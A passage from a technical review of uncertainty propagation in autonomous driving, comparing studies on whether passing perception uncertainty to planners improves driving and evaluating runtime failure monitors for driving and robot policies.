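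*UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in open-pit mines, where slopes and dust hide large areas. Its network divides space into small blocks and gives each one an explicit probability of being unknown, based on how often lidar beams reached it in recent frames. A block observed in three of the last five frames has a 40% probability of being unknown. Training penalises trajectories that enter unknown space, and the planner also considers unknown space when choosing between trajectories. *UnsDrive* reports better collision avoidance and more robust long-distance driving than adapted urban systems in closed-loop tests in a mining simulator.

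This is useful for hidden areas, which a scale attached to detected objects does not cover. But the 40% reflects how often the lidar reached the area, not the chance that something is there. It also does not help with strange objects in plain view. If the lidar reaches the cyclist in the cape in every frame, the unknown probability is zero. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that comparing several separately trained networks can help detect such unfamiliar situations, but they object that training multiple models makes deployment much more expensive.

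## Does passing uncertainty on improve driving?

In the example of the bag and the cyclist, a planner that received the probabilities made the better choice. It is less clear how much this matters in complete driving software. Several tests report a benefit, but few separate the effect of passing on uncertainty from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

### Better forecasts, similar plans

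In a 2024 workshop paper, *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Andrei Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues presented an early test. (Boris Ivanovic, who led the work on HAICU, is a different person.) They ran HAICU, which takes class probabilities as input, and Trajectron++, which does not, on scenes from PUP. Both networks fed the same chance-constrained planner.

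| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, best of five samples | 1.11 m | 0.96 m |
| Negative log-likelihood of the forecast | −2.30 | −2.96 |
| Average distance between the plan and the human's path | 0.454 m | 0.449 m |
| Closest distance to another vehicle | 8.46 m | 8.48 m |

HAICU's forecasts were clearly better, but the plans were only half a centimetre closer to what the human did.

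The test was open loop, and its design allowed little difference between the two networks' results. The planner received the human driver's final position as its goal, followed a constant-speed reference path towards it, and incurred a heavy penalty for leaving that path. The two networks' forecasts were equally accurate for the next step and differed mainly further ahead. By those later steps, the planner had new forecasts and the test had returned the car to its recorded position. Ivanovic and colleagues add that the vehicles whose forecasts visibly differed posed no danger to the car.

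Resetting the car during a test can hide a large error. Suppose a poor forecast makes the car brake 0.5 m/s² too gently. If the test resets it every half second, it never gets more than about 6 cm too far forward. Without resets, after four seconds it is 4 m too far forward and going 2 m/s too fast. *Lao Siji* (2026) similarly reports that open-loop scores on NAVSIM only weakly reflect closed-loop driving.

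### Three predictors and one planner in closed loop

Several of the same researchers then ran a closed-loop version, described in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* by Shah and colleagues. They used nuPlan's challenge scenarios, in which simulated vehicles react to the car. They also added a simple predictor that assumes constant velocity for every vehicle and a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m for every forecast. All three predictors fed the same planner, which looked either three or eight seconds ahead. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and the table gives standard errors.

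| Horizon | Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Overall score | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| 3 s | Progress relative to the human | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| 3 s | Time to collision | 1.44 ± 0.57 s | 0.89 ± 0.63 s | 0.71 ± 0.36 s |
| 8 s | Overall score | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| 8 s | Progress relative to the human | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
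| 8 s | Time to collision | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 1.19 ± 0.40 s | 1.69 ± 0.75 s |

With an eight-second horizon, HAICU leads Trajectron++ by 0.24. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for HAICU's other leads is much weaker. It is 0.08 ahead of Trajectron++ at three seconds, and 0.02 and 0.07 ahead of constant velocity at the two horizons, each with a standard error of about 0.06. Comparing the predictors scenario by scenario might give more precise estimates, since all three were tested on the same scenarios.

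Shah and colleagues conclude that passing on class uncertainty helps the car generalise to complex scenarios, but their experiment did not compare driving with and without uncertainty propagation. nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the input that distinguishes it. HAICU was trained with class probabilities on PUP, which may have made it a better forecaster even without them. It also kept the shared network that accounted for most of its original accuracy gain on PUP.

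### Was HAICU better calibrated?

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to better calibration, but their calibration measure does not support this. For forecasts, the expected calibration error compares the probability stated for each region with how often the true position falls inside it.

| Measure on nuPlan (3 s / 8 s) | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
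| Negative log-likelihood | −1.68 / 1.95 | −1.50 / 3.29 | 40 / 1,720 |
| Forecast error, best of five samples | 0.38 / 5.70 m | 0.33 / 4.71 m | 0.57 / 3.87 m |

HAICU's calibration error is slightly higher than that of Trajectron++ at three seconds and the same at eight. The claim that it is better calibrated rests on its lower negative log-likelihood and lower entropy, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are. Neither is a measure of calibration alone. For a one-dimensional Gaussian forecast with stated standard deviation s and true errors of standard deviation σ, the expected negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

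ln s + σ² / (2s²)

Suppose a predictor makes Gaussian forecasts with a root-mean-square error of 2 m and a stated standard deviation, s, of 2 m. It is calibrated, and its average negative log-likelihood is 1.19 without the constant term (lower is better). A second predictor has an error of 1 m but states an s of only 0.7 m. It is overconfident, yet it scores better, at 0.66. Entropy depends only on s, so it doesn't measure whether the forecast is right.

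The constant-velocity predictor is a problem for the study's broader claim that likelihood and entropy predict driving quality better than point accuracy does. Its likelihood is by far the worst, but the planner drove better with it than with Trajectron++ at both horizons. One reason may be that a few large misses dominate the likelihood. With a standard deviation of 0.14 m, a single 3 m miss adds 225 to the negative log-likelihood. A large miss several seconds ahead may hardly affect a planner that gets a new forecast at every step.

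Another possible explanation for Trajectron++'s poor result is the width of its forecasts. Their entropy at eight seconds corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 2.4 m, compared with about 1 m for HAICU. A 95% chance constraint would then require margins of roughly 6 m and 2.3 m, before counting the size of the vehicles. The car may have had too little room, which would fit its progress of 0.43.

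The researchers also multiplied the covariances by a fixed factor before passing them to the planner, which partly tests this explanation. These scores have standard errors between 0.03 and 0.06.

| Covariance multiplied by | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

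HAICU scored best when its covariance was scaled to a third. Dividing the covariance of Trajectron++ by four, which halves the standard deviation, raised its score by only 0.02, so the width of its forecasts is probably not the main problem. Shah and colleagues think its forecasts also miss plausible manoeuvres, such as a following vehicle's right turn, which puts the keep-out regions in the wrong places. This explanation fits the small effect of scaling, but they support it with example scenes rather than a count of such misses.

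Both models' scores fall as the covariance grows, and the decline is if anything smoother for Trajectron++. This does not support the paper's description of HAICU's response to scaling as predictable and Trajectron++'s as erratic. The scores may also be noisy. HAICU scored 0.73 without scaling, but if this test used the eight-second horizon, the same setup scored 0.79 in the main comparison. That difference is about as large as HAICU's lead over constant velocity.

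The study shows that the choice of predictor can greatly change closed-loop driving when the planner uses the whole predicted distribution. Of the two learned networks, the one with the better likelihood produced better driving at eight seconds, even though its sampled paths were further from the truth. This is a good reason to stop choosing predictors by distance error alone, but it is only indirect evidence that passing on uncertainty from perception improves driving.

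Even closed-loop nuPlan runs the planner without the communication delays and scheduling limits of a real stack, which is why *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it "pseudo-closed-loop". Those delays and limits could matter for methods that need extra computing time to handle uncertainty.

### Other attempts to switch uncertainty on and off

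Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*. Their modular stack estimates whether another vehicle will turn or go straight, forecasts its path with a covariance, and adds the uncertainty in the car's own position. It then works out which part of the lane is safe before planning. They simulated 100 two-vehicle encounters at a junction without traffic lights.

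| Version | Collisions | Reached the exit safely |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 100% |
| Random guess at the other vehicle's intent | 29% | 71% |
| Straight-line forecasts | 9% | 80% |
| Near-perfect position measurements | 5% | 95% |
| Planner that ignores uncertainty | 36% | 64% |
| Planner with chance constraints | 10% | 58% |

Most of these comparisons change more than the uncertainty, so they don't show how much of the apparently large benefits comes from passing it on. The version without intent estimation received a random intent, stated with certainty, that was wrong two thirds of the time, so its results show the harm of false information. A test of uncertainty would pass on the most likely intent without its probability. The full system already does something similar, because its decision module acts only on the most likely intent. The planner that ignores uncertainty also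 could not forecast turns, and 35 of its 36 collisions involved a left-turning vehicle.

The version with near-perfect measurements collided five times, even though it had better information than the full system. Xu and colleagues say the smaller covariance made it drive more aggressively and left too little room to brake. If so, the margin for position error had been making up for something else, such as braking distance. The difference is also small. If both versions were equally safe, a gap of at least five collisions in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

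The planner with chance constraints did receive the forecasts and their covariances. But as the covariances grew, the required clearance exceeded the width of the lane, and in 14% of planning cycles the planner found no solution. It then repeated its last workable command, which sometimes caused a crash. So the benefit of passing uncertainty on depends on whether the planner can still act when uncertainty is high. The full system was safer but slower, taking 11.9 seconds to cross, compared with 7.7 for the planner that ignored uncertainty.

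In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) kept the forecasts fixed and changed the planner. One planner used only each road user's most likely future. The other planned for several possible futures, with the same first part of the plan for all of them. The researchers ran both planners on 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, with six learned predictors and with perfect forecasts. The first row below averages the results for the six learned predictors.

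| Forecasts | Most likely future only: collisions, score | Several futures: collisions, score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 13%, 0.65 | 5%, 0.82 |
| Perfect | 12%, 0.75 | 2%, 0.88 |

Most of the hedging planner's advantage probably comes from differences other than considering several futures, including how the planners search for free space. Its advantage was 0.17 with learned forecasts and still 0.135 with a perfect forecast, which contains only one future and so leaves nothing to hedge against. The hedging planner also drove about 1 m/s slower with the learned forecasts.

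For a driver based on a vision-language model, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, report one of the largest improvements. DriveMind keeps four written interpretations of the scene, each linked to a manoeuvre such as stopping or going straight. For each new observation, the model scores how well every interpretation fits and updates its weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(score / β)

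The setting β controls how quickly the weights change. If β is 0.5 and two equally weighted interpretations score 0.9 and 0.4, their weights become 73% and 27%. After another observation with the same scores, they become 88% and 12%. A separate network generates the trajectory from a weighted average of all four interpretations.

Using four weighted interpretations, with memory of earlier ones, raised the driving score from 68.5 to 81.4 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The gains were about 20 points at junctions without signals and with oncoming traffic, where intentions are often unclear. The baseline had a single interpretation and no memory, so some of the improvement may come from memory. With two interpretations, the score was only 70.0. Going from two to four also added slowing down and changing lanes to the starting options, and these additions may matter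 more than the weights.

Shi and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. They also tried adding the method to other driving models, but the results were unstable. A more informative test would keep all four interpretations and their history, but give the trajectory network only the one with the highest weight.

Among jointly trained networks, UniUncer gained only a little from explicit uncertainty, and part of that gain came from its gate. Zeng and colleagues found that adding unknown-space information to UnsDrive raised both its driving score and success rate in closed-loop tests. This fits the idea that explicit uncertainty helps most where a lot is hidden.

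### How much is there to gain?

A planner is unlikely to gain more from better uncertainty estimates than from knowing exactly what will happen. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that knowledge helped four learned planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, scored out of 100.

| Planner | No forecasts | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts |
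|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 54.8 | 68.2 | 64.0 |
| GameFormer | 26.7 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 51.1 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| DIPP | 56.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

Planners scored between 8 and 30 points higher with forecasts than without them, but making the forecasts perfect added at most 1.4 points. On 80 harder scenarios, perfect forecasts lowered all four scores. A planner that used its information well could not do worse with perfect forecasts, so the limited benefit reflects weaknesses in these planners rather than the value of information in general. The planners may also have adapted to imperfect forecasts during training.

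Distelzweig and colleagues got a much larger improvement by giving a rule-based planner more manoeuvres to choose from, including lane changes, which raised its score on the hard scenarios from 41.9 to 63.7. A planner can't respond well to a 40% chance of a cyclist if none of its candidate plans avoids the cyclist.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) did a similar test for perception. PLUTO, a planner that normally receives the true positions of all objects, scored 64.7 with them and 61.4 with camera-based features from the jointly trained network VAD. Giving VAD's planner the true scene raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8, while changes to the network's design and training raised it to 56.4. Removing perception errors therefore raised the two planners' scores by only 3.3 and 4.5 points. The gain may be larger on real roads, because simulated images are usually easier to interpret than real ones with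 rain, glare and dirt on the lens.

### Modular planners against learned ones

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) is the most controlled of the direct comparisons. Look froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its learned planner with sixteen conventional ones. These took UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and drivable-area map as input, and sent plans in the same format to the same controller. Look tested them in 436 closed-loop scenarios in HUGSIM.

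Nine of the sixteen conventional planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD, a gain of 9.7 ± 1.4. The sixteen averaged 33.5, so replacing the learned planner with just any conventional one would not have helped much. The best planner gained about 18 points with stationary and oncoming cars, but nothing with cars that steered at it. Using the same perception, it completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car.

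This result weakens the argument that a narrow interface is the main limit on driving quality. UniAD's planner received learned features with more detail than any list of boxes, but a planner that used the readable outputs did better. However, Look compared planners, not whole architectures, and both versions relied on UniAD's perception, which was trained jointly with planning. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The test also does not measure the value of uncertainty, because it included no version of the conventional planners with the probabilities switched off.

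Comparisons of complete systems are harder to interpret because the systems differ in many ways. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*'s main results, camera-based models scored from 38.7 to 86.8, while PLUTO scored 64.7 when given the true scene. Some of the camera-based models use one front camera, others use several, and some add lidar. Some learned from the internal features of an expert driving program, and SimLingo, which scored 85.1, builds on a vision-language model. Scores among camera-based models vary so widely that the label "end-to-end" predicts little about how well a system will score.

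In another example, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared *TiPToP*, their modular system for robot arms, with π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end policy fine-tuned on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. TiPToP had a higher average success rate and used no robot training data, though its separate models for depth, grasping and language each had their own training data. But it had a calibrated stereo camera on the wrist, while the policy used ordinary images from a wrist camera and an external one. TiPToP also observed the scene only once before carrying out its whole plan, while the policy ran at 15 steps a second. Most of TiPToP's failures were unstable grasps that it did not detect, a weakness of planning from a single observation rather than of modularity itself.

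### An experiment that would isolate the architecture

A fair comparison would give every system the same recordings, sensors, labels, number of parameters, computing time and driving options. Researchers could then separately vary what perception passes to the planner and whether planning errors adjust perception during training.

| | Perception trained separately | Perception trained with the planner |
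|---|---|---|
| Readable outputs only | Modular stack | Joint training through a narrow interface |
| Learned features | Separate training with a wide interface | Jointly trained network |

Comparing the rows would measure the information lost at the interface, and comparing the columns would measure the benefit of joint training. A fifth version could be an end-to-end policy that learns from driving alone, but it would use fewer labels, so its result would partly reflect the lack of those labels.

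To test whether passing on uncertainty helps, the researchers would need to run each version with readable outputs in three settings. The first would pass on the calibrated probabilities and covariances, and the second would pass on point estimates with a fixed safety margin. The third would shuffle the uncertainties among similar objects, which keeps the average level of caution the same but removes the information about particular objects. If the planner drives as well with shuffled uncertainties as with the real ones, the benefit comes from larger margins. The researchers would have to retrain or retune the planner for every setting, since a planner tuned for one kind of input may handle another badly.

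Researchers should also compare collision rates at equal progress, because any system can avoid collisions by driving slowly. Many of the scenarios should include hidden road users, poor light or objects of unclear class, and every version should drive the same scenarios in closed loop with realistic delays. This would take far more runs than most of the studies above used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 5% to 3%, they would need about 1,500 independent runs of each version.

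## Can a learned policy signal that it is unsure?

A system that does well in driving tests will still sometimes fail on the road, and the people overseeing it need a warning. An end-to-end policy has no interfaces between modules where they could look for one, but a runtime monitor can still use the policy's inputs, internal features and outputs. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

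A useful monitor catches most failures, raises few false alarms, and gives people or software enough time to act. A lower alarm threshold catches more failures and catches them earlier, but it also raises more false alarms.

### Disagreement between copies

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their answers can differ where data are sparse, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off.

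Neither method is meant to detect aleatoric uncertainty. For the pale object at night, well-trained copies might all agree on a 40% chance of a cyclist. Copies can also share a mistake. If the training data included no rain capes, they may all classify the cyclist in the cape as a bag.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied this idea to a network that chose a steering angle from a small camera image. They learned a probability distribution over the network's weights, from which they could draw many slightly different networks. Their "decision confidence" is the share of these networks that steer within a small distance ε of the chosen angle:

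confidence = P(|sampled angle − chosen angle| ≤ ε)

The guarantee in the title concerns how many networks to draw. To estimate the confidence to within θ, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the number of samples n must satisfy

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Measuring the agreement between the networks to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability, requires 738 samples. The guarantee covers only the precision of this measurement, not whether the networks are right.

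Michelmore and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a stationary car 40 m ahead. Below 70% confidence, the car slowed and alerted the operator, and below 60% it braked and asked the operator to take over. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0% to 90%, give or take 5 points. In familiar conditions, the car stayed safe and never stopped to ask for help. But they set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so the thresholds might not work for other hazards.

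Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to warn and to plan. Each network k gives a probability density q_k(y | x) that an expert who observed x would drive the trajectory y. The warning signal is the variance of the logarithms:

u(y) = Var_k [ln q_k(y | x)]

If three networks score a trajectory −2.0, −2.1 and −2.2, the variance of their scores is below 0.01, compared with about 12.7 if the scores are −2, −3 and −10.

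To plan, the car chooses the trajectory whose lowest score from any network is highest. A trajectory with scores of −1, −1 and −20 therefore loses to one with −4, −5 and −4, although two of the three networks score the first higher. Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that town didn't have. Compared with a single network, worst-case planning raised the success rate from 74% to 87% on unusual turns and from 70% to 88% on hills. On roundabouts it raised the rate from 20% to 42%, so the car still failed on most runs there.

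The test of the warnings used 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and measured the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful predictor, while a single network's likelihood for its plan was not. In an extended version, the car requested a demonstration from an expert when the variance was high and learned from it. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond at once, whereas a human passenger would first need time to look up and understand the scene.

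Ensembles take a lot of compute when the policy is a very large network, so much of the later work looks for warning signs in a single policy.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty score measures how much an observation differs from familiar ones. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robot arms that learns such scores from successful runs alone. They argue that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all.

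Their most consistent score comes from a second network, which learns to turn the features of familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise Z. The score is the squared length of the result:

score = ‖Z‖²

One score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. In a task where each observation consists of 274 numbers, a familiar observation should score about 274, because each number contributes 1 on average, and an unfamiliar one tends to score higher. Another score comes from a network that learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The trained network usually copies those outputs badly when the input is unfamiliar.

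Novelty scores can detect epistemic uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar inputs. They give little warning about a grainy night image if the training data contained many such images. They can also flag something new but harmless, such as a kangaroo standing well away from the road.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The best results in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. A detector with 76% balanced accuracy could, for example, miss 24% of failures and raise false alarms on 24% of successes. Someone who had to choose one detection score in advance would probably do somewhat worse, because these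 averages use the best result in each setting.

On average, the fastest scores raised an alarm before a successful run would have finished. But in the examples, the alarm came when the nut slipped from the gripper or a fold went wrong. That is early enough to stop a robot, but a car needs the warning before a collision.

### Setting the alarm threshold

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction, the method that robot planners use to set distances from pedestrians. Here the calibration data are novelty scores from successful runs, split into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ_t at each moment t and a typical spread s_t. For each run in the second group, the software finds the largest amount by which the score ever exceeded the average, in units of s_t. It then takes the value h that 95% of these largest excesses stay below, and sets

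threshold at time t = μ_t + h × s_t

The threshold can therefore rise when scores normally rise, such as when the gripper closes. Because h comes from the worst moment of each run, a new successful run should have at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at any point and causing a false alarm.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. A strict 5% limit also needs at least 19 runs in the second group, and several of the real-robot settings had between 12 and 18. With 12 runs, even setting h to the largest excess guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

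A bigger problem is that the new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. In simulation, the thresholds still worked well after the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm. On the real robot, they started some runs with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour. With thresholds from ordinary runs, most scores then flagged too many runs, in some cases nearly every successful one. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

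Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped. But a car has no such runs before its first snowfall, and warnings matter most in unfamiliar conditions.

### Plans that keep changing

A policy that replans before finishing its current plan produces overlapping plans. If it plans sixteen steps, carries out eight and plans again, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Large differences between the two sets of steps suggest that the policy is behaving erratically.

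Comparing single plans would cause false alarms. Suppose a policy gives equal probability to passing a parked van on the left and on the right. Two plans drawn from it will disagree half the time, even though nothing has changed. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws many plans each time and compares the two distributions. A switch from 90% left to 90% right then counts as a large difference, but an unchanged 50–50 split counts as almost none. The paper's score, STAC, is the sum of these differences over a run, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds the 95th percentile for successful runs.

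STAC can react to either kind of uncertainty if that uncertainty makes the plans unstable. It misses consistent errors, such as a robot confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues' full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

They tested it on two simulated robots closing a box, with box sizes outside the training range, and on a real robot pushing a chair. The chair test had ten failed and ten successful runs.

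| Monitor | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the policy's features | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Video check | 69% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Sentinel (STAC and video) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The first row shows that novelty does not always lead to failure. The novelty score raised an alarm in every run with unusual boxes, but the policy succeeded in 41% of those runs.

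Combining the two checks helped most when the robot got stuck or drifted off course. In simulated tests with mainly such failures, STAC alone caught 44% and the combined system, Sentinel, caught 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats this case for combining specialised detectors. But each added detector can add false alarms. The chair test was small, and catching all ten failures is compatible with a true miss rate of about 25%.

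The warnings were also slow by driving standards. Sentinel took an average of 9.6 seconds to detect a failure in the chair test, and the vision-language model took about 14 seconds to answer a query. Agia and colleagues say they aim to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

Later tests of STAC were less favourable. Xu and colleagues found that on the nut task its alarm came at step 352 on average, while successful runs took about 151 steps. Replacing its constant threshold with one that varied over time brought the alarm forward to step 119. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per decision because it drew 256 plans, and a car at 50 km/h travels 20 m in that time. FAIL-Detect's best score took 0.04 seconds.

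*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks a different kind of consistency in driving models that write out their reasoning, by comparing the planned trajectory with the manoeuvre described in the text. If the model mistakes a cyclist for a bag and both the text and the trajectory reflect that mistake, the check doesn't detect it.

### Probes trained on past failures

A probe is a small network or formula that learns to predict something from a larger network's internal features. If researchers have examples of failures, they can train a probe to predict failure directly. It may pick up any pattern that preceded failures in its training data, whether the cause was a blurred image, an unfamiliar object or a bad grasp. Unlike an ensemble, it does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, and it has no special means of detecting new kinds of failure.

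*SAFE* (2025) trains such probes for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The probe reads the features in the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score. *SAFE* trains it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tests it on other tasks.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over simulated tests. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random scores would give 50%.

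| Failure signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability the policy gave to any part of its output | 56% | 62% |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Consistency of successive plans, one sample each | 74% | 74% |
| Novelty score from FAIL-Detect, adapted | 80% | 71% |
| Distance to features of past successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE probe | 81% | 78% |

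The first and third rows leave out policies to which the method did not apply, so small differences mean little. The policy's output probabilities were the weakest signal. Its internal features were more informative, and the trained probe did better than measuring distances between features on new tasks, but not on familiar ones.

On a real robot arm, SAFE used 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. No method scored above 64% on new tasks. If the scores given to successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 13% of failures for a method at 64%, and about 29% for a method at 78%. SAFE's conformal thresholds also produced more false alarms than intended in three of the five sets of tests, because the calibration runs came from different tasks.

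The probe adds less than a millisecond per decision. In simulation, it could flag many failures around or before when a human judged that the run had gone wrong. In the real-robot examples, it flagged failures after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

*OGAM* (2026) reports better figures for a narrower problem. Its monitor tracks which objects a robot policy attends to, based on the weight the policy gives to each part of the image. Rewording the instructions reduced the success rates of four policies from 100% to between 48% and 92%. The monitor detected 87–100% of failures, typically after 5 to 12 seconds, with 3–5% false stops. Most undetected failures were physical ones, in which the policy attended to the right object but the arm missed it.

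### Warnings from driving networks

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained probes on three driving networks, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer, in closed-loop CARLA tests. The probes predict whether the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. They read separate features for road users, the car's own plan and the map, and give each element i a risk score ℓ_i. The overall score is

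g = τ ln(average of exp(ℓ_i / τ))

This keeps many harmless elements from masking a dangerous one. Suppose nine elements score −4 and one scores 2. With τ = 1, the overall score is about −0.28, which converts to an alarm score of 43%. An ordinary average would give −3.4, which converts to 3%.

The table shows results on new routes, using alarm thresholds the researchers set beforehand. A missed failure counts as zero seconds in the average warning time.

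| Network | Routes | Failures detected | False alarms, share of frames | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 220 new routes | 72% | 6.4% | 1.16 s |
| UniAD | 220 new routes | 72% | 5.5% | 1.18 s |
| VAD | 220 new routes | 69% | 2.7% | 1.07 s |
| DriveTransformer | 20 routes from another benchmark | 68% | 2.9% | 1.08 s |
| UniAD | 20 routes from another benchmark | 50% | 5.6% | 0.73 s |
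| VAD | 20 routes from another benchmark | 65% | 2.8% | 1.16 s |

The probes gave an average of about 1.6 seconds' warning for the failures they detected on the 220 routes. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 m in that time, which is enough for automatic braking to stop it on a dry road. The warning is much shorter than the four seconds that Filos and colleagues looked ahead, and probably too short for a person who is not already watching the road to react.

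A false alarm rate of 5% of frames adds up to three seconds of alarm in every minute of ordinary driving. Because any alarm in the last two seconds before a failure counts as a detection, even a poor monitor detects some failures. One method in the comparison did no better than chance at telling dangerous frames from others, yet it raised an alarm before 32% of DriveTransformer's failures.

On the original test routes, the probe detected 44% of DriveTransformer's failures at its fixed threshold. A simple score based on changes in recent plans and controls detected 60%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The probe did better than this score on UniAD and VAD. Internal features are therefore useful for detecting failures, but not always more useful than the policy's visible behaviour.

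*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested monitors on VAD with recorded drives, and counted a large difference between VAD's plan and the human driver's path as one kind of failure. A novelty score on VAD's internal features reached an area under the curve of only 53%. Some probes scored much higher, but largely because they detected turns, where plans differ from human paths more often. The navigation command alone reached 80% for disagreement about the car's heading. Liang and colleagues' probes relied heavily on features of the car's own plan, so they may also work partly by detecting turns.

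All three networks are trained jointly. A policy whose internal features are not organised around objects and lanes might be harder to probe, although SAFE's results suggest that probing such a policy is possible.

Warnings can also come from the network's own outputs. The driving network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, predicts how likely it is that the driver will take over. *BATON* (2026) compared these predictions with real drives and found them better than chance but far worse than a simple model trained to predict takeovers. In the study's larger test, the best model caught 28% of takeovers at one false alarm per hour. Its median warning came three seconds before the takeover, the longest lead time the test allowed. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the system's failures, so no monitor of the policy alone could predict every takeover.

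High accuracy on simpler tests can be misleading. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) measured a novelty score one second before impact in a basic highway simulator. The score detected merging crashes very accurately, which the study attributes to how different those crashes looked from safe driving.

### Why most alarms would be false

Many of these tests contain far more failures than normal operation would. Suppose a driving system fails on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other trips. In 100,000 trips:

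| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trips with a failure | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 trips without a failure | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only about 2% of the alarms (95 of 5,090) are correct. If half the runs failed, as in the chair test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to 1.9%, and its absence lowers it to about 0.005%. An alarm can justify a mild response such as slowing down or leaving more room. An emergency stop in traffic is much harder to justify, and a safety driver who saw 53 false alarms for every real one would probably begin to ignore them.

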